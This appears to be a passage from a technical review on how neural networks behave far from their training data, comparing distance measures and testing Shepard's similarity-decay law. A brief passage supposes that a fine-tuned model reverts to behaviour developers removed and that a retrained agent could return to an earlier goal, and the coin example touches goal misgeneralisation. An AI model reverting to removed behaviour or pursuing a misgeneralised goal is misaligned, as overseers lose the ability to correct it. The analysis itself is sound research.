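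The error in a ReLU network's straight-line extrapolation depends on the function it was supposed to learn. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) discusses networks trained on f(x) = x² between −3 and 3. A ReLU network that continues with the slope it learned near x = 3 predicts about 6x − 9, which gives 27 instead of 36 at x = 6, and 171 instead of 900 at x = 30. If the target is the absolute value of x, a ReLU network trained on both sides of zero extrapolates almost without error, because the target is also a straight line on each side. The errors differ at the same distance from the data, so distance alone can't predict them.

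The type of unit also affects what a network outputs far from its data. A network of sigmoid units, whose output levels off in both directions, flattened at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A network of GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU that many language models use, returned about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200, where the target is 40,000.

Xu and colleagues also find that ReLU networks learn a linear function correctly everywhere when the training data cover all directions from the origin. Extrapolation errors were much larger when they held one input dimension constant or restricted the data to some directions. They suggest that this is one reason why misleading correlations hurt generalisation, since photographs that show camels only in deserts lack some combinations of features. The coin game's training levels also lack some combinations.

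### High confidence far from the data

A classifier usually turns its class scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between scores. If the scores are straight lines with different slopes, those differences keep growing. With two classes whose scores differ by 0.5 per unit of distance, the probability of the leading class is 73 per cent at a distance of 2, 99.3 per cent at 10 and 99.995 per cent at 20.

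In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove that a ReLU classifier's confidence in some class approaches 100 per cent as almost any input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers. The proof requires only a very weak condition on the network's weights.

To test this, they took images of random noise and multiplied the pixel values until the network reached 99.9 per cent confidence. The median multiplier was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on ten kinds of objects and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. Training the object network to be unsure about noise raised its median multiplier to 45.3 but did not remove the effect. Most of the multiplied images are not valid pictures because their pixel values exceed the permitted range, and the theorem doesn't directly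 cover inputs restricted to that range.

In networks made of Gaussian kernels, by contrast, all the class scores approach zero far from every training example, so the class probabilities approach equality. For example, suppose there are ten classes, the kernels have width 1, and the weights for any two classes differ by at most 10 in total. Hein and colleagues' bound then implies that each class's probability is within one percentage point of 10 per cent once the input is about 3.1 units from the nearest training example.

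### Drift towards a constant answer

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that networks with high-dimensional inputs often behave more like the Gaussian case. As inputs become less familiar, the outputs drift towards the "optimal constant solution", the best answer for a model that must ignore its input. This is the frequency of each class in the training data for a classifier, and the average target value in the training data for a network trained to minimise squared error.

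The researchers tested eight datasets of images and text with several kinds of network. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a separate simple classifier to tell its inputs from the training inputs. The easier this was, the closer the main network's outputs generally came to the constant. The evidence from the text dataset, a set of Amazon reviews, is weaker because they kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified, to make the shift larger. Networks are often less confident when they are wrong, so this selection could have produced some of the movement toward the constant.

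They propose that each layer's weights respond strongly to the few directions that the training inputs use. Unfamiliar inputs have less of their activation in those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer and the output comes mostly from the network's constant terms. In their measurements, these terms alone gave something close to the optimal constant solution.

Some inputs did not follow this pattern. Blurring photographs of faces moved an age-predicting network's outputs towards the constant, but adding speckled noise moved them away from it and raised the predicted ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. Inputs optimised to fool the network were also exceptions.

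A later paper, *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), describes the drift exactly under one assumption. It covers networks that read a table of labelled rows and predict the labels of new ones. The assumption is that a new row is so unusual that the network gives nearly equal attention to all the labelled rows. Every such row then gets the same prediction, so accuracy on these rows equals the share of them in the class that prediction favours. The result does not establish how often unusual rows meet the assumption.

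### Why the far-field results differ

Confidence rises to 100 per cent in some of these findings and falls to the base rate in others. Rocha and colleagues argue that the settings explain the difference: outputs grow linearly in networks with unlimited outputs and no normalisation, while softmax outputs, normalisation and high-dimensional inputs favour a constant. Softmax outputs and normalisation can't be the whole explanation, because the classifiers in Hein's theorem have softmax outputs and their confidence still rises to 100 per cent, and Kang's networks showed similar trends with and without normalisation.

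A better explanation may be that "far" means different things in these papers. Hein and Xu make an input larger while keeping its direction, which strengthens the signal passing through the network. Most of Kang's tests change the kind of input while keeping pixel values in the normal range, which usually weakens the signal. If an unfamiliar style of picture cuts the signal to a tenth, multiplying every pixel by 30 makes it three times as strong as for a normal picture. The speckled faces also fit this explanation, because the noise increased the activations in the layer that Kang and colleagues examined.

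In Hein's own tests on ordinary images, the network trained on ten kinds of objects had an average confidence of 95 per cent on new pictures of those objects, 80 per cent on house numbers and 74 per cent on classrooms. Confidence fell on the unfamiliar images but stayed far above the 10 per cent that equal probabilities would give. It was 83 per cent on random noise, which looks less like the training pictures than a classroom does.

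### How far similarity stays informative

Suppose a network must decide which of two known items is closer to a new one, and chooses each with a probability proportional to its similarity to the new item. If similarity is exp(−distance) and the items are at distances 5 and 6, their similarities are 0.0067 and 0.0025, so the network picks the nearer item 73 per cent of the time. Adding a constant background of 0.1 to both similarities reduces this to 51 per cent, which is close to chance, even though similarity still decreases with distance.

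Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025), in *Bound by semanticity*, simplify this into a similarity that equals 1 up to some distance *e*, the resolution, and 0 beyond it. Let *b* be the average share of the space that lies within *e* of a point, and assume that the share is the same everywhere. They measure generalisation by how often the model picks the nearer of two random items. With probability 2b(1 − b), exactly one item is within *e*, and the model picks it correctly. Otherwise it sees no difference and guesses. Its accuracy is therefore

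2b(1 − b) + ½[1 − 2b(1 − b)] = ½ + b − b²

For identification, the new item is identical to one of the two known items. The model has to guess only if the other is also within *e*, which happens with probability *b*, so its accuracy is 1 − b/2.

| Share of the space within *e* | Generalisation accuracy | Identification accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

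Up to *b* = 0.5, the model generalises better as it gets worse at telling items apart (identification). Beyond that, both get worse, because too many items look the same. If some regions of the space are more crowded than others, generalisation accuracy is lower still. Identification also gets harder with more items. At *b* = 0.5, its accuracy falls from 75 per cent with two items to about 25 per cent with eight.

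Nurisso and colleagues first tested the theory on a ReLU network that learned which of several points on a circle were closest. The network developed a limited resolution during training because it gave distant pairs a negative score, which the ReLU turned into zero. The similarity it assigned to pairs fell roughly linearly with distance before reaching zero, and a version of the theory with linear decay fitted the results well. This is a counterexample to the idea that training always produces an exponential gradient, though the network was very small.

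They then trained a convolutional image network on bird photographs with two objectives: recognising the species and judging which species are more closely related. Giving relatedness more weight improved those judgements but worsened species recognition. That fits the theory, but many networks would do worse on an objective given less weight in training.

The language-model test asked which of two people was born closer to a given year. Three models became less accurate as that year moved away from both birth years, with an apparent resolution of about 70 to 80 years. Distance doesn't make the question harder for someone who can subtract, because for any year after both births the answer is the younger person. Two vision-language models, which take both images and text, had a similar problem when judging which of four shapes was closest to a red cross. These tests support the claim about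 limited resolution, but they did not measure identification, so they are not evidence for the tradeoff in large models.

### What remains when the effect of training fades

A network always produces some output, so when training has little effect on that output, something else determines it. If that is a constant default, its safety depends on the training objective. Kang and colleagues set up an image-labelling task with ten classes and a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A network trained to predict these rewards defaults to their averages, which are 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 for each label and 0 for abstaining. It therefore abstained more often as the images became noisier. A standard classifier did about as well on familiar images but almost never abstained on unfamiliar ones, because abstaining was never the right answer in its training. Both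 networks can drift towards their defaults in the same way, but only the reward-predicting network becomes cautious as a result. The task involved only single decisions, and Kang and colleagues leave agents that act over many steps to future work.

A linear continuation is dangerous when large outputs can cause harm. Ziomek and colleagues give the example of a robot arm whose controller sets voltages from camera images. If the scene is brighter than anything in training, the controller might output an extreme voltage. A constant output would avoid this, but Rocha and colleagues point out that people are less likely to suspect a wrong value when it is plausible than when it is absurd.

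Far from the new training data, a network may keep behaviour it learned earlier. In the kernel description, training adds a correction to the network's earlier output, and the correction's size at a new input depends on the kernel. Suppose a model complies with a certain kind of request with probability 0.9 everywhere, and developers train it on one example to bring this down to 0. With the Gaussian kernel of width 1, the probability after training is 0.35 at a distance of 1 from that example, 0.78 at 2 and 0.89 at 3. Real fine-tuning needn't follow this formula, and a large model's kernel needn't be Gaussian. But if the correction does fade with distance, the model goes back to the behaviour the developers were trying to remove, and a retrained agent might go back to an earlier goal in the same way.

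## Competing measures of distance from the training data

A claim that the effect of training fades with distance is only as precise as its measure of distance. The experiments described so far measured distance using human judgements, a network's final layer or a kernel, and researchers use several other measures too. The choice of measure can even change which of two inputs counts as further from the data.

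### Two clusters and two test points

Suppose each training example is a pair of numbers. Half the examples cluster around (−3, 0) and half around (3, 0), with a standard deviation of 0.1 along each axis. One test point, P, is at (0, 0), midway between the clusters. Another, Q, is at (3, 1), directly above the right-hand cluster.

| Measure | P | Q | Further away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight-line distance to the centroid | 0 | 3.16 | Q |
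| Distance to the nearest training example | about 3 | about 1 | P |
| Mahalanobis distance, one covariance for all the data | 0 | about 10 | Q |
| Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cluster, using that cluster's covariance | 30 | 10 | P |

The centroid is the average of all the training examples, here (0, 0), so P's distance from it is zero even though no training example is near P. Mahalanobis distance uses the data's spread as its unit. The vertical spread is 0.1, so Q's height of 1 counts as 10 units. With one covariance for all the data, the horizontal spread is about 3, because it includes the gap between the clusters. Within one cluster it is 0.1, so P is 30 units from the cluster's centre.

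Which order is more useful depends on the task. If a network has to tell the clusters apart, P is the harder case because the network's boundary runs somewhere between them. If the right answer depends on height, which hardly varied in training, Q is riskier.

### Distances from one input to the data

The simplest measures compare raw inputs. For images, this can be the straight-line distance between pixel values, √Σ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)². For text, it can be the KL divergence between word frequencies, Σ p(w)·log[p(w)/q(w)], where p(w) is a word's share of the new text and q(w) its share of the training text. These measures need only the data, so nobody can tune them to a particular network. But they don't capture meaning. "The film was dreadful" and "I hated that movie" mean nearly the same thing but share no words. For images, Carstensen and colleagues found that pixel distances matched human similarity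 judgements far worse than network distances did.

Cosine distance to the centroid compares representations instead. If φ(x) is the representation of input x and μ is the average representation of the training data, the distance is

1 − φ(x)·μ / (‖φ(x)‖ ‖μ‖)

Cosine distance to the centroid needs only one stored vector, and it suits training data that form a single compact group, such as a narrow fine-tuning set. It does not detect gaps between groups. In the two-cluster example it is undefined, because a centroid at (0, 0) has no direction.

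Nearest-neighbour distance is one minus the highest cosine similarity between the new input and any training example. Computing it means searching the whole training set, which takes a lot of computation for a large model and is impossible for outsiders if the developer keeps the data private. It also doesn't depend on how many examples are nearby, so one stray or mislabelled example can make an input look familiar. Averaging over many neighbours reduces this problem.

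The general formula for Mahalanobis distance is

√[ (φ(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ) ]

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds the data's spread in each direction and the correlations between directions. For a representation of 1,024 numbers, Σ has 524,800 distinct entries, so estimating it takes a lot of data. The formula also treats the data as one elliptical cloud, which is why P looks so familiar when both clusters share a covariance.

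Another option is to fit a probability model to the training data and use −log p(x) as the distance, so improbable inputs count as distant. For text, the usual version is perplexity, exp[−(1/T)·Σ log p(wₜ | earlier words)], where T is the number of words. A model that gives every word a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. The distance depends on the probability model. A model with two Gaussian clusters makes Q about 10¹⁷³ times as likely as P, while a single Gaussian fitted to the same data makes P the most likely point.

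In spaces with many dimensions, an input can be unlike the data even when a correct probability model gives it a high likelihood. If a representation consists of 1,024 independent numbers, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the most likely point is the mean, but nearly every sample lies between 30 and 34 units from it. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in the representations of 10,000 harmless prompts. Ninety per cent of them lay in a thin shell around their mean, so an input exactly at the mean would be unlike any of them. Tests of "typicality" therefore check whether an input's distance or likelihood is close to the usual value for the data.

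### Distances between whole datasets

A developer may want to know how far a whole set of new inputs is from the training set. The Fréchet distance uses only the averages and covariances of the two sets:

‖μₚ − μ_q‖² + tr[ Σₚ + Σ_q − 2(Σ_q^½ Σₚ Σ_q^½)^½ ]

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In one dimension the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. The Fréchet distance does not measure anything else about the shape of the data. One broad Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the two clusters has a Fréchet distance of zero from them, though about half its points fall in the empty region between −2 and 2.

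Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel *k* to compare inputs. For inputs x and x′ from one set and y and y′ from the other,

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where E denotes an average. This is large when inputs resemble their own set more than the other. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) notes that with a "characteristic" kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The Gaussian kernel has this property, but its width is a free choice. If it is too wide, all pairs look alike, and if it is too narrow, no pairs do. *OpenLVLM-MIA* (2025), a benchmark for methods that guess whether an image was in a model's training data, sets the width from the median distance between pairs. It then shuffles the inputs between the sets to check whether a difference could be due to chance.

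Optimal transport measures the least average distance that the points of one set would have to move to turn it into the other. The result, the Wasserstein distance, is

W(p, q) = min E‖x − y‖

where the minimum is over all ways of pairing the points. It needs a distance between individual inputs to start from, and it is costly to compute for large sets. A test set packed tightly around P is about 3 units from the training data. But a test set drawn entirely from the right-hand cluster is also about 3 units away, because half the training data would have to move 6 units to match it. The measure therefore can't distinguish a test set that is unfamiliar from one that is merely narrower than the training data. There are also versions that compare outputs instead of inputs. *Energy-based Automated Model Evaluation* (2024) describes one that estimates a classifier's error from the Wasserstein distance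 between its predicted class probabilities and the training labels.

### Distances from gradients

All these measures could call two inputs close even if training on one had no effect on the other. Gradient similarity, which is the neural tangent kernel from the previous section, addresses this directly. It is the product at the end of the formula for how a small training step of size η on x′ changes the output at x:

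Δf(x) ≈ −η · ℓ′ · ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

where ℓ′ is the slope of the loss at x′ and ∇f lists the effect of each weight on the output. Influence functions extend the idea to the end of training, by estimating how the final output would differ if one example had counted for slightly more or less.

For the simplest model in the two-cluster example, f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient with respect to the weights is the input itself. A training step on (3, 0) changes the output at Q as much as at (3, 0), since the dot product with (3, 0) is 9 in both cases, and leaves the output at P unchanged. A different network would give different values.

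Computing gradient similarity requires the model's weights and a gradient for each example, with one entry per weight. The similarity changes during training and is accurate only for small steps. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes a related measure, the projection norm, which is the distance between the weights a model reaches when trained on the original data and those it reaches when trained on the new data.

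### Image similarity and CLIP

The most informative way to test whether distance predicts accuracy is to change the training data and retrain the model. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) did this with CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions from hundreds of millions of web pages. CLIP recognises objects in sketches much better than models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. One possible reason is that CLIP's training data contain sketches similar to those in the test.

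One study of CLIP measured the cosine similarity between each test sketch and its nearest training image, using representations from another CLIP model. Accuracy was 35 per cent for sketches whose nearest neighbour had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69 per cent for sketches with duplicates in the training data. This is consistent with a generalisation gradient, but sketches with close neighbours may also be easier to recognise for other reasons, such as showing the object in a common pose.

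To separate these explanations, the researchers combined ImageNet with about 200 million web images, then removed every web image that was closer to a test sketch than the closest ImageNet photograph was. This removed 8.3 million images and made the combined set no closer to the sketches than ImageNet alone. After retraining, accuracy on sketches fell only from 50.2 to 44.8 per cent. A model trained only on ImageNet with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would be expected to score about 14 per cent on sketches. Nearest-neighbour distance was the same for both training sets, so it can't explain this gap of about 30 points.

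*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, used a trained classifier to separate photographs from "renditions", such as drawings, paintings and clip art. The researchers found that renditions still made up at least 6.4 per cent of a filtered training set from the earlier work. The filter might remove sketches of dogs that resembled a test sketch while leaving thousands of sketches of other things. They then trained CLIP on sets of 57 million images with different proportions of renditions.

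| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on them as the model trained on random web images. The ratio stayed about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so more photographs would probably not have closed the gap.

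These results are consistent if CLIP can combine a style learned from one object with an object learned in another style. A sketch of a dog would then be easy for a model trained on photographs of dogs and sketches of cats, even if no single training image is close to it. The relevant measure would be the separate distances to the nearest familiar style and the nearest familiar object, which a single nearest-neighbour distance mixes together.

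### Text similarity and language models

*Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance* (Yauney, Reif and Mimno, 2023) compared how well six measures predicted the performance of three language models on a varied set of multiple-choice tasks. The measures were the KL divergence between frequencies of word pairs, MAUVE, which compares whole sets of text representations, the highest cosine similarity to any training document, the average similarity to the nearest 1,000 documents, and two kinds of perplexity.

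None of the correlations was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The threshold was so strict that even a correlation of −0.67 between KL divergence and one model's score did not reach it, so the experiment could have missed a moderate relationship. But the questions that a model answered correctly were also not consistently closer to its training data than those it got wrong. The measures did not significantly correlate with one another either, so it is hard to treat them as rough estimates of a single underlying distance.

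Distance predicted performance when the task stayed the same. Yauney and colleagues translated increasing portions of each English forum post into other languages and asked a model trained mostly on English which forum each post came from. Accuracy tended to fall smoothly as the translated share rose. They then asked whether the same posts had been written before or after noon. The text was just as similar to the training data, but accuracy was no better than guessing.

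As the noon question shows, any measure that uses only inputs gives the same distance whatever the model has to do with the input, so it can't reflect the difficulty of the task. The researchers also caution that their benchmark tasks may all have been so close to the training data that the remaining differences didn't matter.

If a single measure of distance determined how well models generalise, a model that generalised unusually well to one unfamiliar test should usually do so on others. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, using two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2. They fine-tuned the models on up to 128 examples of natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. At intervals during training, they tested each model on the same kind of data it was trained on and on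 seven other datasets for the same task.

A model that improves on familiar data often improves everywhere, which would make all the scores rise together. To remove this effect, the study predicted each unfamiliar score from the familiar one, kept only the prediction error, and correlated these errors between pairs of datasets. The correlation was positive for some pairs and negative for others, and the sign for a given pair could change between models. The largest OPT model, fine-tuned on one dataset, scored 86.0 per cent on a second and 49.7 per cent on a third, where guessing would give 50. The study covers one task and very small fine-tuning sets, but it is evidence against ranking unfamiliar datasets on a single scale for every model.

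### Accuracy on the line

Learning theory does connect distance to accuracy, though loosely. A standard bound is

|acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′)

where acc_D(f) is model f's accuracy on distribution D and *d* is a distance between distributions. If *d* is 0.3, a model with 80 per cent accuracy on familiar data could have anything from 50 to 100 per cent on the new data.

In practice, a model's accuracy on familiar data usually predicts its accuracy on new data. For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on new data against its accuracy on familiar data. After a transformation that stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent, the points usually fell close to a straight line. The line explained 99.6 per cent of the variance for a recreated ImageNet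 test set and 98.4 per cent for satellite photographs from later years. Accuracy on the new data was highly predictable but usually lower.

Their explanation uses two classes of points with Gaussian noise around each class average. The shift multiplies the distance between the averages by α and the noise by γ, and also moves the averages in a random direction. For a linear classifier trained without knowledge of the shift, the transformed accuracy on new data is close to α/γ times the transformed accuracy on familiar data. If α/γ is 0.7, an accuracy of 90 per cent on familiar data falls to about 82 per cent on new data, and 99 per cent falls to about 95.

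In a space with many dimensions, moving the data in a random direction hardly affects the classifier's result, because that direction is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to the one the classifier uses. A shift can therefore put new data much further from the training data without making the model less accurate. A movement of the same length could make the model much less accurate if an adversary chose the direction.

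The straight-line relationship has exceptions. Among models that detected tumours in tissue images with 95 per cent accuracy at familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50 to 95 per cent. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to small photographs, the line explained only 44 per cent of the variance. It explained 93 per cent when they used noise of similar strength with the same covariance as the photographs. So the direction of a change can affect predictability even when its size is about the same.

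*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) identifies another exception, in which a misleading feature combines with wrong labels. In its digit-recognition task, a digit's colour predicted its label more reliably in training than in testing, and some training labels were wrong. Models trained until they fitted the wrong labels departed from the usual trend, while models whose training stopped earlier followed it. Colour here is like the proxies in goal misgeneralisation.

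### Distance as a warning sign

Distance might still help flag suspicious inputs, even if it can't predict accuracy. Ganguly and colleagues built a system called T3 that learns only from safe text, about 40,000 ordinary requests to AI assistants, and treats text that differs from it as possibly harmful. T3 uses three models to represent text and measures how a new text's nearest neighbours overlap with those of the safe examples.

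In an initial comparison on 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, Mahalanobis distance ranked a random toxic text as further away than a random safe one 94 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for straight-line distance to the average. T3 did even better on several benchmarks. On one of them, OffensEval, it wrongly flagged 2 per cent of safe texts when set to catch 95 per cent of offensive posts. The best other system tested wrongly flagged 52 per cent, and most of the older distance methods wrongly flagged more than 90 per cent.

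These tests may overstate how well distance detects harm. The safe texts were mostly instructions to an assistant, while several of the toxic sets consist of social media posts or comments, so a detector could separate them by genre alone. On BeaverTails, whose harmful questions look more like ordinary requests to an assistant, the two versions of T3 ranked harmful text as further away only 73 and 61 per cent of the time.

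The choice of reference data matters as much as the formula. Ganguly and colleagues also tried pairs of assistant replies, using the reply people preferred in each pair as the safe set. Every method did about as well as chance. The preferred replies also contained plenty of profanity, and the cosine similarity between the two replies was above 0.95. Human preferences can therefore depend on differences that are tiny in a representation.

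### The danger of circularity

One possible defence of the similarity-decay law against these mixed results is that researchers have not yet found the right measure of distance. *LMD3* (2024) makes a similar argument in reply to Yauney and colleagues, claiming that the right measure could explain much of the variation in language models' performance. That may be true, but if researchers count whichever measure fits the results as the right one, no result could disprove the law.

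As an extreme example, an input's distance could be defined as −ln(r), where *r* is the model's performance on it as a fraction of its performance on the training data. An input on which the model performs half as well would be at distance 0.69, and one on which it performs a tenth as well would be at 2.30. Every model's performance would then fall exactly exponentially with distance, even if it varied at random between inputs, so the curve would predict nothing.

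Nobody proposes this definition, but choosing among many measures after seeing the results has a milder version of the same effect. Suppose a researcher tries six measures on each of 24 layers and correlates each of the 144 candidates with accuracy across 16 tasks. Even if the candidates were independent and unrelated to accuracy, the strongest correlation would typically be about 0.65, positive or negative.

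Researchers can legitimately fit a distance measure to a model's behaviour if the measure then predicts behaviour they didn't use to fit it. So the main safeguard is to fix the measure in advance, including the layer, the reference data and any kernel width, and test it on kinds of shift they didn't use to choose it. New examples of the same kind of shift are a weaker test, because a measure that works for blurred photographs may not work for drawings.

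Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) give a good example of how to compare distance measures in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*. They took image classifiers trained on ImageNet and computed several distances between ImageNet and altered versions of it, including the Fréchet distance, MMD and how easily a separate classifier could tell the two sets apart. Using artificial alterations, they fitted a line to predict the loss of accuracy from each distance. They then used these lines to predict accuracy on shifts caused by how people had collected the images, such as sketches and video frames. They grouped similar shifts together so that a method could not do well just because it had been fitted on a shift similar to the test.

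Most of the distances were informative about artificial shifts they had not been fitted to, but they failed on natural ones. Using the classifier's average confidence as the estimate of its accuracy worked better. The difference between artificial and natural shifts may explain why the Fréchet distance has looked good elsewhere. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* cites work in which it beat a confidence-based method, but Guillory and colleagues report that distances like it struggle with natural shifts.

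Their own predictor, the drop in the model's average confidence between the familiar and the new images, cut the prediction error on natural shifts by about 46 per cent. It uses only the model's outputs, so it doesn't require measuring the distance between inputs. It would presumably fail on inputs like those in Hein's theorem, where confidence approaches 100 per cent far from the data.

Gradient similarity has a subtler circularity problem, though it is not fitted to accuracy. By definition, it gives the effect of a small training step, so finding that this effect shrinks as gradient similarity falls only confirms the formula. A real test would use similarities computed before training to predict the model's behaviour after thousands of steps, when the gradients have changed.

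## Where neural representations break the law's assumptions

Fixing a measure of distance in advance prevents circularity, but it doesn't guarantee that behaviour will fade with that distance. Shepard's law needs four things to be true of the space in which researchers measure it:

- The distances between inputs stay the same as the network learns and as the context changes.
- Distance is a true metric. An input is at distance zero from itself, the distance from *a* to *b* equals the distance from *b* to *a*, and a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route.
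- Responses change smoothly, so a short distance means a small change.
- Inputs that need similar treatment in the task are close together, and inputs that need different treatment are further apart.

Trained networks can violate all four. A better measure of distance repairs some of the violations, but others defeat any single number.

### Similarity that is not a metric

The objection to metrics began with human judgements. *Features of Similarity* (Tversky, 1977) describes an experiment in which two groups of 77 students rated the similarity of the same 21 pairs of countries, with the countries in each pair presented in opposite orders. They gave higher ratings when comparing the less prominent country to the more prominent one, such as North Korea to China, than when comparing them the other way round. In another experiment, 32 people judged whether two briefly flashed letters were the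 same. They wrongly answered "same" 17.1 per cent of the time when the letter they were judging formed part of the reference letter, as F forms part of E, and 12.4 per cent of the time when the roles were reversed.

Tversky proposed replacing distance with a comparison of features. If A and B are the sets of features of *a* and *b*, the similarity of *a* to *b* is

S(a,b) = θ·f(A ∩ B) − α·f(A − B) − β·f(B − A)

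The three terms cover the features that both items have, those that only *a* has and those that only *b* has. The function *f* measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. People who judge how similar *a* is to *b* focus on *a*, so Tversky expects α to be larger than β. Suppose each stroke of a letter counts as 1, and θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. F has three strokes, and E has the same three plus one more. The similarity of F to E is then 3 − 0.2 = 2.8, and the similarity of E to F is 3 − 0.8 = 2.2.

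Defenders of geometric models reply that they can keep a symmetric distance and add a bias for each item, for instance one that depends on how crowded the space is around it. This works better than it may seem. If the prominence of separate features adds up, Tversky's formula gives

S(a,b) − S(b,a) = (α − β)·[f(B) − f(A)]

so the asymmetry depends only on one number per item. Shepard's measure *g* even cancels a bias of this kind. If the probability of answering *b* to *a* is proportional to e^(−d) times a bias for *b*, the biases drop out of the formula and *g* equals e^(−d).

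Networks can generalise asymmetrically too, even when the kernel is symmetric. For example, if the kernel counts the strokes two letters share, training on F with a target of 1 gives a prediction of 3/3 = 1 for E, but training on E with the same target gives only 3/4 = 0.75 for F. The difference comes from the denominator, a single number for each letter that equals the kernel between the letter and itself, which here is its number of strokes.

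The triangle inequality is harder to defend. In Tversky's example, Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are neighbours, and Cuba was similar to Russia in its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. If similarity is e^(−d), the inequality requires the similarity of Jamaica and Russia to be at least the product of the other two similarities. If those are both 0.6, it must be at least 0.36. Tversky doesn't claim that such examples refute the inequality, because the data may fix only the order of the distances, and adding a large enough constant to every distance always restores the inequality without changing their order. But the exponential law rules this out if identical items have a similarity of 1, because each similarity then determines an exact distance.

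The yellow-line maze has the same structure. The gem has the yellow line's colour and the red line has its shape, but the gem and the red line share neither colour nor shape.

Context can also change which of two items is closer to a third. When Tversky asked people which of Sweden, Poland and Hungary was most similar to Austria, 49 per cent chose Sweden and 36 per cent Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14 per cent chose Sweden and 60 per cent Hungary. He proposed that people give more weight to features that divide the current set into groups. A geometric model can reproduce this by weighting its dimensions differently in each context, but then the space is no longer fixed, and the model can't make predictions until the weights are known.

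Feature models have a version of this problem too. *On the similarity of features* argues that people already rely on similarity judgements to identify features, so nobody can define features independently of context. Tversky's study of 12 vehicles partly answers this objection. One group listed the vehicles' features and another rated their similarity. A combination of shared and distinctive features, each weighted by how many people listed it, correlated at 0.87 with the ratings, even though Tversky did not use the ratings to choose those weights.

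### Small changes with large effects

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, in a direction chosen to make a network give a different output. An altered picture can look unchanged to a person.

A simplified classifier shows how this is possible. Suppose it adds up the 150,528 values of a colour image, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. If an attacker raises every value with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every value with a negative weight by 0.01, the score rises by about 15. Randomly raising or lowering each value by 0.01 typically moves the score by only about 0.04, even though both altered images are the same straight-line distance from the original. A real network isn't linear, but close to a given input it often behaves enough like this classifier for the attack to work.

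A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which the network can stretch the distance between two inputs. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) explains that a large constant allows small changes in the input to cause drastic changes in the representation. The constant describes only the worst case, so a network can have a large one and still respond smoothly to nearly all ordinary changes.

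No distance between pixel values can distinguish the harmful change from the harmless one, because both are the same size. Distance in a late layer predicts the output better, since the harmful change moves the image's representation a long way there. But if the network now labels a picture of a cat as a dog, the picture's representation may be close to those of real dogs. The late-layer distance then correctly predicts that the network will treat the picture as a dog, but doesn't indicate that this is a mistake.

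### Different inputs with the same representation

The reverse problem is feature collapse, which *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes as a network mapping unfamiliar inputs to the region of its representation where familiar inputs lie. This can happen because training doesn't require a classifier to preserve differences that don't help it classify the training data. In the previous section's example, a network needs only the first coordinate to separate the clusters around (−3, 0) and (3, 0). If it discards the second, it gives (3, 100) the same representation as (3, 0).

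The law still holds in one sense, because the later layers receive the same representation for both inputs and so treat them identically, as the law predicts at distance zero. However, distance no longer works as a warning that a learned goal will go wrong. If the coin agent's representation left out the coin, a level with the coin in the middle would be at distance zero from a training level, and the agent would run past the coin as competently as it ran in training.

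The usual remedy is a two-sided limit called a bi-Lipschitz constraint:

K_L·d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ K_U·d(x, x′)

where h(x) is the representation of x. The lower limit rules out collapse and the upper one restricts the sensitivity that adversarial examples exploit. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) explains how to obtain both limits from residual layers, which add a correction to their input, so that h(x) = x + g(x). If *g* stretches distances by a factor of at most *L*, and *L* is less than 1, the layer multiplies any distance by something between 1 − *L* and 1 + *L*. A technique called spectral normalisation keeps *L* small by rescaling the weights.

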